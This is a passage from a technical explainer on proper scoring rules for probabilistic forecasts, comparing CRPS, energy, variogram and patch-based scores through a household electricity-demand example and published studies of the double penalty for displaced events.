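| A dip instead of a rise, 50 points away | 135.21 | 6.79 | 80.37 |

The mean squared error in the table uses only the mean of each forecast distribution. The energy score extends the CRPS to whole fields, so it requires complete ensemble members. Skok and Pic generated 1,000 for each forecast.

At a shift of 25 points, the displaced forecast's squared error is 68 per cent higher than that of the forecast with no event, its CRPS is 33 per cent higher and its energy score is 38 per cent higher. The probabilistic scores therefore reduce the disadvantage but don't remove it. The forecast with no event starts to do better at a shift of about 15 points on every score. For squared error, this is close to the 16.7 points expected from the earlier general result, because two bell curves of this width have a correlation of one half when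 they are that far apart.

All three scores rise slowly for small shifts, roughly with the square of the distance, and level off for large ones. The CRPS is only 14 per cent higher at 50 points than at 25, although the position error is twice as large. At 50 points the forecast event and the real one hardly overlap, and the CRPS is practically the same whether the forecast has a rise or a dip there.

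The energy score gives an even stranger result, since it is better for the dip 50 points away than for the rise 25 points away. This is probably because Skok and Pic built the members with values so strongly correlated along the line that each member moves up or down almost as a block. A member that is high everywhere can partly make up for both the missing rise and the false dip, but shifting the whole line can't correct a rise in the wrong place.

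The rows with extra spread are for a more cautious forecaster, who keeps the distribution centred at 50 everywhere but doubles its standard deviation around the supposed event. If the location is wrong, the CRPS is 4.92. This is much better than the displaced event's 5.96, because the wide distribution allows for the possibility that no event happens there, but still worse than the 4.48 for forecasting no event at all. Even in the right location, the extra spread improves the CRPS only to 4.27. It also allows for unusually low values, which this event never produces.

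None of the forecasts in the table varies the event's position across its members, which is the kind of hedging that helped in the household example. There, an ensemble with half its members in the second slot and half in the third has a loss of 2 if the peak comes in either of those slots and 6 if it comes in the first or fourth. Such an ensemble escapes the double penalty only if its range of positions includes the real one often enough. Adding members doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

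### Two different ensembles with the same CRPS

An ensemble can match the forecaster's probabilities for every slot and still have members that look nothing like a real evening. If the forecaster draws the four slots independently, many members have no peak or several. In a large ensemble of this kind, every slot still has a 25 per cent chance of 4 kW, so the CRPS is 3, the same as for the one-peak ensemble, whose four members each have the peak in a different slot.

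*Evaluating Generative Time-Series Models on Data with Point Masses* (Xu, 2026) turns this into a test for any ensemble of time series. The test shuffles the values among the members at each time step, independently of the other steps. Every step keeps the same set of values, so the CRPS cannot change, and the measured difference was within rounding error on all of the paper's datasets. If we shuffle the four members of the household ensemble this way, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one ends up with two or more peaks and another with none.

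Xu applied the shuffle to a flow model, a neural network that turns random noise into sample series, on data with many zeros such as rainfall and ride requests. The test measured the error in the length of runs of zeros. For rain, shuffling made this error 3.4 times as large, so the model had learned something about dry spells that the CRPS did not reflect. On one set of ride requests, shuffling made almost no difference because the model had learned almost nothing useful about the length of the gaps. Its runs of zeros averaged 5.8 steps, against 26.7 in the data.

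The CRPS can even favour the model that predicts run lengths less accurately. On another set of ride requests, the flow model had a CRPS of 3.10, and a simpler model that first predicts whether a value is zero had 8.79 (lower is better). But the simpler model's error in run lengths was only a third of the flow model's.

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found the same split between places. They trained a generative model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead. Its 500-member ensembles had a better CRPS than random draws from past years at every gauge and lead time. But the random draws did better on a score that compares differences between pairs of gauges. The model seems to have exaggerated the link between Atlantic City and New York, where sea levels already rise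 and fall almost in step.

One remedy is to apply the CRPS to a quantity that depends on the whole path or map. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) scores the averages and maxima of areas between 120 and 3,828 km across, and notes that the best CRPS at every point does not guarantee the best CRPS over areas when nearby points depend on each other. For the household, we can score the highest demand of the evening. The one-peak ensemble always gives 4 kW, so its CRPS is 0. The independent ensemble gives a 32 per cent chance that the highest demand is zero, and its CRPS is 0.40.

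### Is the penalty deserved?

There is a good case that the displaced forecast should score worse. A forecaster who puts a peak in one slot with certainty, when it could equally come in three others, has made a false statement, and the penalty in the formula for the household evening exactly matches the size of the error. The forecaster could have avoided it by expressing the uncertainty. The forecasts that Skok and Pic displaced are similar, since they give a wrong position with certainty. A user who needs the probability of high demand or heavy rain at a particular point gets better information from the forecast with no event than from one with the event in the wrong place.

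This defence depends on the forecaster having an honest alternative, which someone who issues probabilities usually has. It is less convincing as a way to rank two flawed forecasts, since a proper score guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, add that the true distribution is unknown in practice, so nobody can tell whether a forecast matches it. The choice is nearly always between imperfect forecasts.

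Lledó, Skok and Haiden (2024), in *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, distinguish two faults of point-by-point scores, the extra penalty for a displaced event and the insensitivity to how far it is displaced. Because of these faults, an intrinsically better forecast may not get a better score. Overconfidence can explain the extra penalty but not the insensitivity to distance. On an evening when the peak falls in the fourth slot, a forecast that was certain of the first slot is exactly as overconfident as one that was certain of the third, and both have a CRPS of 8.

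A displaced forecast therefore scores worse than a flat one for a defensible reason, at least if the user cares about each time or place separately. Giving near and far misses equal scores is justified only if a peak one slot away is as useless for the user's purpose as a peak three slots away.

Proper scores can take distance into account. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) applies the CRPS to the time of an event, where it is also strictly proper. If we number the household's slots from 1 to 4 and score the slot number, a certain forecast of slot 1 gets a penalty of 1 when the peak comes in slot 2 and a penalty of 3 when it comes in slot 4. If the peak is equally likely in every slot, the honest forecast of equal chances gets an average penalty of 0.625, compared with 1.5 for naming slot 1 with certainty and 1 for naming slot 2.

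The timing scores that Gilbert and colleagues used for London homes are of this kind. They need a single event with a clear time. The household example was built to have one, but a real day has one only if we define the event as the day's highest half-hour. If a home has two peaks of nearly equal height, a small change in either can move the peak time from breakfast to evening. Similarly, a rainfall map with a dozen storms has no single position to score.

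## Do scores for whole paths reward the right shape?

The household's one-peak ensemble and the ensemble that draws each slot independently both had a total CRPS of 3. To tell them apart, we need a score that treats the evening as one outcome with four coordinates. Forecasters mostly use the energy score and the variogram score for this, because both can be calculated directly from ensemble members, without a formula for the joint distribution.

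### The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, extended the CRPS to whole paths. If $y$ is the observed path and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast $F$, the energy score is

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert .$$

The double bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences over all slots. With a single slot, the formula reduces to the CRPS. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean and has the same unit as the data. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) notes that the score allows direct comparison of point forecasts and ensembles. For a point forecast, the second term is zero and the score is the distance between the forecast path and the real one.

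For an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the score is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}\lVert x_m-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{n}\lVert x_m-x_n\rVert .$$

Some authors replace $M^2$ by $M(M-1)$, which leaves out the comparison of each member with itself. This suits members drawn at random from a larger distribution. The four household members are the whole distribution, so $M^2$ is correct here.

Suppose the peak comes in the third slot. One member of the one-peak ensemble matches the outcome exactly and the other three are each $4\sqrt2=5.66$ away, so the average distance to the outcome is 4.24. The average distance between members is also 4.24, counting each member's zero distance to itself. The energy score subtracts half of the second average from the first, which gives 4.24 − 2.12 = 2.12. For the independent ensemble, the score is 4.53 − 2.20 = 2.33.

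### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, took a different approach. Their score compares differences between pairs of slots:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Bigl(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Bigr)^2 .$$

The user chooses the weights $w_{ij}$ and the exponent $p$. For an ensemble, the expectation is the average over the members. Many papers sum over ordered pairs, which doubles the result. The unordered form used here, with equal weights and $p=0.5$, is the default in *corrscore* (Nguyen, 2026), a software package for scoring forecasts of correlations.

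With $p=0.5$, a difference of 4 kW counts as 2. On any evening, the slot with the peak differs from the other three, so three of the six pairs have an observed value of 2 and the rest have 0. For any pair, half the members of the one-peak ensemble have their peak in one of the two slots, so the expected value is 1. Every pair is wrong by 1, and the squared errors total 6. In the independent ensemble, the two slots differ in only three-eighths of the members, so the expected value is 0.75 and the total is $3\times1.25^2+3\times0.75^2=6.375$.

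| Forecast | CRPS, summed over slots | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-peak ensemble | 3 | 2.12 | 6 |
| Independent slots | 3 | 2.33 | 6.375 |
| 1 kW throughout | 6 | 3.46 | 12 |
| Zero throughout | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Certain peak in the wrong slot | 8 | 5.66 | 16 |
| Certain peak in one chosen slot, average over many evenings | 6 | 4.24 | 12 |

Both scores rank the one-peak ensemble ahead of the independent one, by 10 per cent on the energy score and 6 per cent on the variogram score. But on an evening when the forecast with a certain peak puts it in the wrong slot, both scores still rank that forecast below one with no peak. The penalty is the same whether the peak is one slot out or two. In Skok and Pic's artificial fields, the energy score also ranked the forecast with no event above the displaced one.

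The margin is narrower than for the sum of absolute errors, though, which matters for a forecaster who names one slot and is sometimes right. To beat the zero forecast, the forecaster must be right on more than 29 per cent of evenings under the energy score, compared with 50 per cent under absolute error. To beat a flat 1 kW forecast, the thresholds are 39 per cent under the energy score and 62.5 per cent under squared error. For a point forecast, the energy score is the square root of the evening's squared error, and taking the root before averaging gives a few bad misses less weight.

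On the variogram score, any forecaster who does better than chance beats the zero forecast, mostly because there are only four slots. The score uses absolute differences, so if the forecast peak and the real peak are in slots 2 and 3, that pair counts as correct even though the forecast has the two values the wrong way round. With four slots, that is one pair in six. In a day of 48 half-hours, a displaced peak gets 92 pairs wrong and the zero forecast gets 47 wrong, so the forecaster would have to be right 49 per cent of the time to beat the zero forecast. The energy score's 29 per cent threshold doesn't depend on the number of slots.

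### What the variogram score leaves out

Adding 1 kW to every slot of every member leaves the differences between slots unchanged, so the one-peak ensemble still has a variogram score of 6. Its energy score rises from 2.12 to 2.88. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, recommend using several scores together partly because the variogram score cannot detect this kind of bias.

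The variogram score can also give a perfect 0 to a forecast whose shape is upside down. If the peak comes in the third slot, a forecast of 4 kW in every slot except the third has exactly the right absolute differences between slots. Its energy score is 8, the worst possible for a forecast limited to 0 or 4 kW per slot. Because some wrong forecasts do as well as the truth, the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) summarizes Scheuerer and Hamill's defence that scores for single quantities can already check the marginals, so a joint score should concentrate on the dependence.

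The exponent $p$ does not affect the ranking in the household example, because demand is always 0 or 4 kW, so changing $p$ multiplies every score by the same factor. It matters when peaks vary in height. The penalty for missing an 8 kW peak is twice that for missing a 4 kW peak at $p=0.5$, four times at $p=1$ and 16 times at $p=2$. With a large $p$, a few extreme evenings can determine the ranking.

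Alexander and colleagues measured this with eight forecasting models fitted to exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each set. They took each model in turn as the truth, simulated 5,000 outcomes from it for each date and scored all eight models on them. With one of the models as the truth, a wrong model got a better variogram score than the true one on 31 to 32 per cent of single outcomes at $p=0.5$, and on 50 to 54 per cent at $p=2$. The figure was roughly 40 per cent for both the variogram score with $p=1$ and the energy score. A proper score can make such errors because properness concerns only the average over many outcomes. But a verification study may have only a hundred or so outcomes, and with samples that small $p=2$ often ranked the models wrongly. Alexander and colleagues concluded that $p=0.5$ worked best in most settings.

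The weights are also a matter of judgement. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), which describes a widely used R package, leaves them to "subjective expert decisions". For maps, Pic and colleagues mention weights that decrease with the distance between two places, since values at distant places are usually only weakly related and comparing them mostly adds noise.

Such weights also make the score depend on distance in the household example. Suppose each pair's weight is 1 divided by how many slots apart the two are, and the real peak is in the third slot. The zero forecast then scores 10, while a forecast of a certain peak scores 13.33 if it puts the peak in the first slot, 12 in the second and 9.33 in the fourth. The near misses now score better than the far one, and the forecast for the fourth slot even scores better than the zero forecast. It also scores better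 than the forecast for the second slot, which is just as close to the real peak, but only because a slot at the end of the evening has fewer near neighbours and so fewer heavily weighted pairs.

### Does the energy score notice wrong dependence?

The energy score is often criticised because it hardly changes when a forecast has the right marginals but the wrong dependence between them. In the worst case that Alexander and colleagues cite, forecasting two perfectly correlated quantities as unrelated raises the score by only 7 per cent. Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score to address this, and found it distinctly better at detecting wrong correlations, both in simulations and for wind speeds at five wind parks in Colorado.

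Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, isolated the effect in real data. They took forecasts from three large pretrained time-series models on 14 tasks and kept the set of forecast values for each variable and time fixed, changing only which values occurred together in a path. They started by combining the values at random. Linking neighbouring times according to past persistence improved the variogram score over time by about 22 per cent and the energy score by 2.7 per cent. Linking different variables according to their past correlations improved the variogram score across variables by 4.7 per cent and the energy score by 0.02 per cent.

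Percentages can mislead here, however, because part of every energy score comes from uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, which makes any improvement look small. In practice, the difference between two forecasts' scores should be judged against its random variation. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, therefore used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference by the uncertainty in that average. A result above about 2 indicates a real difference.

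They first repeated the kind of simulation that had given the energy score its poor reputation, with two normally distributed quantities. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation 0.3, the energy score was only 5 per cent worse than for the true forecast, against 25 per cent for the variogram score with $p=1$. But the energy score did slightly better on the test. With a true correlation of zero and 512 forecasts, its test result reached 4 once the forecast correlation was 0.4 or more, while the variogram score needed a correlation of 0.6.

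Another of their simulations resembles the household example and is based on the household study by Haben and colleagues. A person showers once each morning at six, seven or eight, which adds a peak of height 5 to one of three time slots, on top of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ziel and Berk compared the true forecast with seven wrong ones, including two flat forecasts, a peak fixed in the first slot and a forecast that draws the slots independently. The energy score separated the truth from all seven, with average test results between about 4 and 14. The CRPS could not distinguish the forecast with independent slots from the truth, as expected. The variogram score failed on some of the wrong forecasts. It cannot detect one that had the right shape but was too high by the same amount in every slot.

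These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Alexander and colleagues, who preferred the variogram score. Ziel and Berk used $p=1$, which had about the same error rate as the energy score in the financial data, where $p=0.5$ did better. Both studies tested whether a score can pick out the true distribution, but neither tested how it ranks a displaced peak against a flat line when both are wrong, which is the comparison in the household table.

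The energy score needs a large ensemble to do this well. When Ziel and Berk varied the number of members, the test needed about 1,000 for full strength against three of the wrong forecasts. Against the forecast that treated the slots as independent, even 16,384 may not have been enough. Weather ensembles often have about 50. The variogram score already worked fairly well with 16 or 32 members, although it cannot detect some errors at any ensemble size. Adding slots also makes the task harder. With nine slots instead of three, only the energy score reliably identified the true distribution, and only with the larger ensembles. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) studies the same problem more generally, measuring how often each score tells the true distribution from a wrong one when the dimension is high and the samples are few.

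### Other joint scores

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean path $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each slot varies and how the slots vary together:

$$\mathrm{DSS}(F,y)=\log\det\Sigma+(y-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

The score is very sensitive to wrong correlations when the data are normally distributed. In the simulation with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, it changed by about 175 per cent. But any forecast with the right mean and covariances scores as well as the true distribution, even if it contains no evening with a proper peak. The score also requires inverting $\Sigma$, which is impossible for the one-peak ensemble because its four slots always add up to 4 kW. It is also impossible for point forecasts, which have no spread, so the score cannot compare a displaced peak with a flat line. To make $\Sigma$ invertible, an ensemble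 needs more members than slots, or at least 49 for a day of half-hours, and a detailed rainfall map has far more grid points than any weather ensemble has members.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the exact outcome. It is strictly proper. In the household example, the one-peak ensemble gives every real evening a probability of 25 per cent and scores 1.39, while the independent ensemble gives it 10.5 per cent and scores 2.25. None of the other scores here separates the two ensembles as clearly. The zero forecast and the displaced peak both score infinity because they gave the real evening no chance. The logarithmic score gives no credit for being close, and for continuous quantities it needs a density, which an ensemble doesn't provide.

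Ziel and Berk proposed multiplying the CRPS by a score for the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes dependence separately from the marginals. The product is strictly proper if the quantities are continuous, but only proper otherwise, as with household demand that is often exactly zero.

The energy score belongs to a larger family called kernel scores. A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two paths are, and the score is

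$$S_k(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,y).$$

Choosing minus the Euclidean distance as the kernel gives twice the energy score. A different kernel changes which paths count as similar, so it could in principle treat a peak at 7.30 as nearly the same as one at 7.00.

A signature kernel compares two paths by taking the inner product of their signatures. The signature of a path is an infinite list of numbers, calculated from repeated integrals along the path, that records how its coordinates changed and in what order. *Non-adversarial training of Neural SDEs with signature kernel scores* (2023) gives an unbiased way to estimate the signature kernel score from sample paths, and *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) applies the score to weather forecasts. The score is strictly proper under certain conditions, including that the paths carry extra information to make their signatures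 unique.

This condition is essential for the household because the signature ignores how fast a path moves and, for a single quantity, keeps only the net change. An evening that starts and ends at zero would have the same signature as one with no demand. Adding clock time as a second coordinate solves this. The second-order terms then include the energy used during the evening, and the timing of the demand first appears in the third-order terms. A forecast of the right peak slightly too late has the correct first- and second-order terms, whereas the zero forecast gets the energy wrong. Such a score should therefore penalize near misses less than the energy score does, though how much less depends on how the user scales time against demand.

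### What recent papers report

Recent papers on forecasting whole paths often report two or more joint scores alongside the CRPS. Choi and colleagues used the energy score for the overall forecast and separate variogram scores for dependence across time and across variables, to see which kind had improved. In *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey with its own experiments, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that the best model can differ depending on whether it is judged on calibration, sharpness, accuracy or compute.

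Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025) give an example of this disagreement in *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*. They forecast German electricity prices over ten short trading intervals before delivery. A seller wants to know which interval will have the highest price, and this depends on the whole path. The paper reports the CRPS for each interval and the energy, Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores for the whole path, the last with both $p=0.5$ and $p=1$, because each joint score is weak at detecting some kinds of error.

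For the busier hours of the day, a statistical method that adds past error paths to a point forecast had the best energy score, 10.18 compared with 10.30 for a neural network. The network had a better Dawid–Sebastiani score, 34.76 compared with 38.43, and a slightly better variogram score with $p=1$. The two methods tied on the variogram score with $p=0.5$.

Chen and colleagues then simulated selling one megawatt-hour for every hour of the 200 test days, each time in the interval where the most forecast paths had their highest price. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible choices to 100 for the best, the network scored about 52.3 and the statistical method 51.8. Always selling in the last interval, which requires no forecast, scored 50.3.

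## Can a proper score tolerate small displacements?

When a forecast is certain of a peak but puts it in the wrong slot, the energy score and the variogram score both rank it below a forecast with no peak. Another approach is to score a feature of the evening that a small shift doesn't change, such as the highest demand. If the forecast puts a 4 kW peak in the second slot and it comes in the third, the highest demand is 4 kW in both the forecast and the observations.

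Pic and colleagues describe a general method for building such scores, which they call aggregation and transformation. The forecaster chooses a function that turns a whole path or map into a simpler quantity, or feature, and applies it to every ensemble member and to the observation. A proper score then compares the results. If there are several features or places, the forecaster sums their scores with nonnegative weights. The variogram score fits this pattern, with the difference between two slots as the feature and squared error as the score.

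The transformation has to come before any averaging over members. In the household example, every member of the one-peak ensemble peaks at 4 kW, but their average is a flat 1 kW.

### Why the score stays proper

Call the function $T$, and write $T(P)$ for the distribution of the feature when the path follows $P$. Suppose that paths really follow $Q$. The observed feature then follows $T(Q)$, so a forecaster who states $P$ gets an average score of $S(T(P),T(Q))$. If $S$ is proper, then

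$$S(T(Q),T(Q))\le S(T(P),T(Q)),$$

and the left-hand side is the average score of a forecaster who states the truth. No other forecast does better on average, whatever function we choose.

The resulting score is usually not strictly proper. If $S$ is strictly proper, the two sides are equal only when $T(P)=T(Q)$, meaning the forecast has the right distribution for the feature. This guarantees $P=Q$ only if $T$ never gives two different paths the same value. A feature that tolerates displacement must give a path and its shifted copy the same value, so a score based on that feature alone cannot be strictly proper.

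A sum of proper scores is proper, because the true distribution gives the lowest average for every term at once. If one term with a positive weight is strictly proper, the sum is too. Pic and colleagues also prove that any kernel score, including the CRPS and the energy score, equals a sum of squared errors over a possibly infinite list of features. Each squared error depends only on the forecast's average for one feature, but together they can determine the whole distribution.

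### Scores for a patch or a window

For maps, the features usually describe a patch, which is a group of neighbouring grid points. The CRPS of the patch mean takes each member's average over the patch, scores these averages against the observed one and then averages over all patches. Hydrologists may prefer the total to the mean, since the total rain in a river basin largely determines the flood risk. For a user who cares about a threshold $t$, Pic and colleagues propose the squared error of the fraction of the patch that reaches it:

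$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}_F[\text{fraction of the patch at or above } t]-\text{observed fraction}\bigr)^2 .$$

When each patch is a single point, these two scores become the ordinary CRPS and the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability. The fractions skill score for rainfall maps also compares fractions of this kind.

Stein and Stoop (2020), in *Neighborhood-based Continous Ranked Probability Score for Ensemble Prediction Systems*, avoid choosing a threshold. They pool all the forecast values in a neighbourhood, from every member and every point, into one distribution $\bar F$. They pool the observed values in the same way into $\bar G$, and calculate

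$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(\bar F(x)-\bar G(x)\bigr)^2dx .$$

At each value $x$, the bracket is the difference between the expected and the observed fraction of the neighbourhood at or below $x$. The neighbourhood CRPS is therefore the fraction score integrated over all thresholds, and is proper for the same reason.

The table applies these scores to the household, with the whole evening as one window and a threshold of 2 kW.

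| Forecast | CRPS of the highest demand | CRPS of the mean demand | Squared error of the fraction above 2 kW | Neighbourhood CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-peak ensemble (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain peak in the wrong slot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent slots | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero throughout | 4 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 1 kW throughout | 3 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.75 |

All four scores rank the misplaced peak ahead of the zero forecast. They also give it the same score as the honest ensemble and a forecast with the peak in the right slot. Timing within the window no longer counts, so a forecaster who has worked out when the occupant comes home gets no credit for it. A battery owner deciding whether to discharge at six or at half past seven couldn't use any of these scores to choose between forecasters.

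Each feature also leaves out more than timing. The flat 1 kW forecast gets a perfect score on the mean, although no real evening looks like it. Pic and colleagues warn about this weakness, since a forecast can be far off at every point and still have the right patch mean. Scoring the highest demand penalizes the flat forecast but does not account for the number of peaks.

The fraction score and the neighbourhood CRPS give the ensemble with independent slots a perfect 0, even though about a third of its evenings have no peak. Both use only the expected fraction, which depends on the marginal distributions alone. Scoring the fraction with the CRPS instead of the squared error would fix this, giving the independent ensemble 0.04 and the honest one 0.

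Dividing a forecast into patches doesn't help unless we summarize each patch. The patched energy score adds up the energy scores of many small patches, but it still compares every value in a patch with the observation at the same point. If the whole evening is one patch, it is the ordinary energy score, so the misplaced peak scores 5.66 and the zero forecast 4. Pic and colleagues' claim that well-chosen patches let patch-based scores escape the double penalty holds only for scores that summarize the patch.

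Machine-learned weather models are now routinely evaluated with scores of this type. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a global ensemble model, reports the CRPS of patch averages and of patch maxima. According to the paper, averaging reduces the double penalty at scales smaller than the patch, while the maximum captures extremes, such as strong winds, that averaging would blur. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) uses the same two summaries on patches of roughly equal area centred on every grid point.

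### Pooling only the forecast

A second version of Stein and Stoop's method pools the forecast over the neighbourhood but compares it with the single observation at the centre. This amounts to treating neighbouring grid points as extra ensemble members. It is convenient when the observation comes from a rain gauge, which gives only one value.

The proof above doesn't apply to this version, because the forecast and the observation no longer undergo the same transformation. Suppose that, in a longer household evening, the forecaster knows a half-hour peak of 4 kW will come at seven, and the neighbourhood of each slot includes the slots immediately before and after it. An honest forecast becomes a one in three chance of 4 kW at half past six, at seven and at half past seven, with a total CRPS of 2.67. If the forecaster instead predicts two peaks, at half past six and half past seven, with nothing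 at seven, the total is 2.22. The false forecast scores better, so the score is improper.

*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses forecast-only pooling to compare a machine-learned weather model with a conventional one at individual stations. It treats the pooled distribution as the forecast under evaluation. The CRPS is then still proper for the pooled distribution, but it no longer rewards an honest forecast on the original grid. For models with different grids, the paper recommends neighbourhoods of equal physical size, so that a 27 km square holds 81 points of a 3 km model and nine points of a 9 km model. To compare models at a common scale, it recommends putting them on a common grid first and using observations at a similar scale.

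Stein and Stoop tried both versions on three-hourly rainfall over France from October to December 2019. They verified a 35-member global ensemble on a 7.5 km grid, a 16-member regional ensemble on a 2.5 km grid and two single forecasts against a 1 km analysis that combines radar and rain gauges. The version that pools both forecasts and observations showed the benefit of the finer ensemble at the scale of the coarser one, and the scores converged as the neighbourhood grew. They concluded that an ensemble already avoids part of the double penalty that a single forecast incurs.

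These systems have different numbers of members, and a small ensemble gets a worse CRPS simply because it is small. *Neighborhood-Based Ensemble Evaluation Using the CRPS* (2022), the published account of the method, therefore adds "fair" versions that correct for ensemble size. In *Diagonal Scores and Neighborhood*, Stein (2025) added a spatial tolerance to another family of ensemble scores by comparing quantiles of the whole neighbourhood.

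### A test with noisy forecasts

Pic and colleagues tested the patch scores on artificial maps of 20 by 20 points. The observed maps were random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every point, and neighbouring points tended to have similar values. One forecast was the true distribution, and the others had a separate random error at each point, in either the mean or the standard deviation. The errors were uniform between $-r$ and $r$, where $r$ was 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5, so these forecasts were wrong at almost every point but their errors averaged out over the map. They ran the experiment ten times, with 500 observed maps each time.

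All the scores got worse as the noise increased. The ordinary CRPS and the Brier score were very sensitive to it, and the CRPS of the patch mean and the squared error of the fraction above 1 were less sensitive. The patch size determined how much noise a forecast could have before the score clearly distinguished it from the truth. Noise in the mean worsened the CRPS-based scores more than noise in the spread did, but the two had similar effects on the fraction score.

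When the standard deviation is 1, a small error $\varepsilon$ in the mean adds about $\varepsilon^2/(2\sqrt\pi)$ to the average CRPS, and a relative error $\eta$ in the standard deviation adds about $\eta^2/(4\sqrt\pi)$. With $r=0.5$, noise in the means raises the ordinary CRPS by about 4 per cent, but the increase is only about 0.7 per cent for patches of three by three points. Averaging nine independent errors cuts their variance to a ninth, while the standard deviation of the patch mean is only a fifth lower than that of a single value, because neighbouring values are correlated.

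The errors in these forecasts cancel over short distances, as do those of a slightly displaced storm. But the test doesn't move any events or include an event-free forecast for comparison. The simulation therefore supports the claim that patch scores tolerate small-scale errors. It doesn't show how far a storm can be displaced before an empty map gets a better patch score, which depends on the size and position of the patches.

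### Features of a path in time

The same method works for time series if we replace patches with periods. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, introduce a model that generates complete future paths, and a benchmark of 94 forecasting tasks for judging such paths. The benchmark applies the CRPS to three features of each path:

- the total over the forecast period, which represents cumulative demand
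- the maximum, which represents peak load
- the first time the path crosses a threshold derived from past data

Scoring the time when a path first crosses a threshold makes the score sensitive to timing again. In the household example, with a threshold of 2 kW, the first-crossing time is the number of the slot with the peak, so near misses again score better than far ones and the honest ensemble again averages 0.625. A path that never crosses the threshold must be assigned a value by convention. If it counts as a fifth slot, the independent ensemble scores 0.76 and the zero forecast 2.5. Like other timing scores, the first-crossing score suits a day with one clear event.

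Yao and colleagues add three scores for the whole path: the energy score, the variogram score and a "differenced" energy score. The last applies the energy score to the initial level and the step-by-step changes, and it makes the double penalty worse. If the real peak is in the third slot, forecasting a peak in the second slot with certainty gives a differenced energy score of 9.80, against 5.66 for the zero forecast. The forecast rises while demand is still flat, then falls when real demand rises. A forecast peak in the first slot, which is further away, scores 8. A transformation can therefore increase the penalty for a near miss as well as remove it.

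Many leading forecasting models produce only marginal distributions, so scoring a maximum or a total requires an extra assumption. Yao and colleagues built paths for these models in several ways. One method draws each time step independently. Another uses the same quantile level throughout, so that a path is high everywhere or low everywhere. For the household, the first method gives the independent ensemble, with a CRPS of 0.40 for the highest demand. The second gives a 25 per cent chance of 4 kW in all four slots and zero otherwise, which scores 2.25. The marginals are identical and correct in both cases.

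A third method estimates from past data how strongly each value depends on the one before. With these paths, Google's TimesFM-3 had an average path score of 0.5446, where higher is better, and the larger PathFM model had 0.5458, a difference that was not significant. On the same tasks, TimesFM-3 had the better marginal score, 0.490 to 0.474. Yao and colleagues also kept PathFM's marginal values and replaced only the links between time steps with ones estimated from past data. PathFM's own paths scored significantly better, so the model had learned something about dependence that the simple estimate did not capture.

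### Choosing the window

The window length determines how large a displacement the score tolerates. The next table gives the CRPS for the highest demand in each window, summed over the windows and averaged over many evenings.

| Forecast | Four windows of one slot | Two windows of two slots | One window of four slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-peak ensemble | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent slots | 3 | 2.03 | 0.40 |
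| Certain peak in one chosen slot | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Zero throughout | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 kW throughout | 6 | 4 | 3 |

With separate windows, equal displacements can receive different scores. Suppose four slots are divided into two windows of two, and the peak comes in the third slot. A forecast that puts the peak in the fourth slot scores 0, because the third and fourth slots are in the same window. A forecast that puts it in the second slot is also off by one slot, but it scores 8, the full double penalty, because the second slot is in the other window.

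Overlapping windows avoid this. Suppose the windows are $w$ slots long and start at every slot, the real peak lasts one slot, and the forecast puts it $d$ slots away. The displaced forecast gets the maximum wrong in every window that contains one peak but not the other, and there are $2d$ of these if $d$ is at most $w$. The zero forecast is wrong in the $w$ windows that contain the real peak, so the displaced forecast scores better when $d$ is less than $w/2$. The same rule holds for a long peak under absolute error, because taking the maximum over a sliding window stretches a one-slot peak to $w$ slots. With half-hourly data and windows of two and a half hours, the displaced peak scores better than the zero forecast if it is at most an hour early or late.

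Pic and colleagues give several reasons for choosing a patch size, including the physics of the problem, the different grids of the models being compared, and a belief that errors below some scale are random. In their study of wind forecasts, they chose patches of three by three grid points, about 75 km across, because these are close in size to the administrative regions for which weather services issue warnings. For a household battery, a sensible window is the range of times over which the owner could discharge it without losing much of the benefit.

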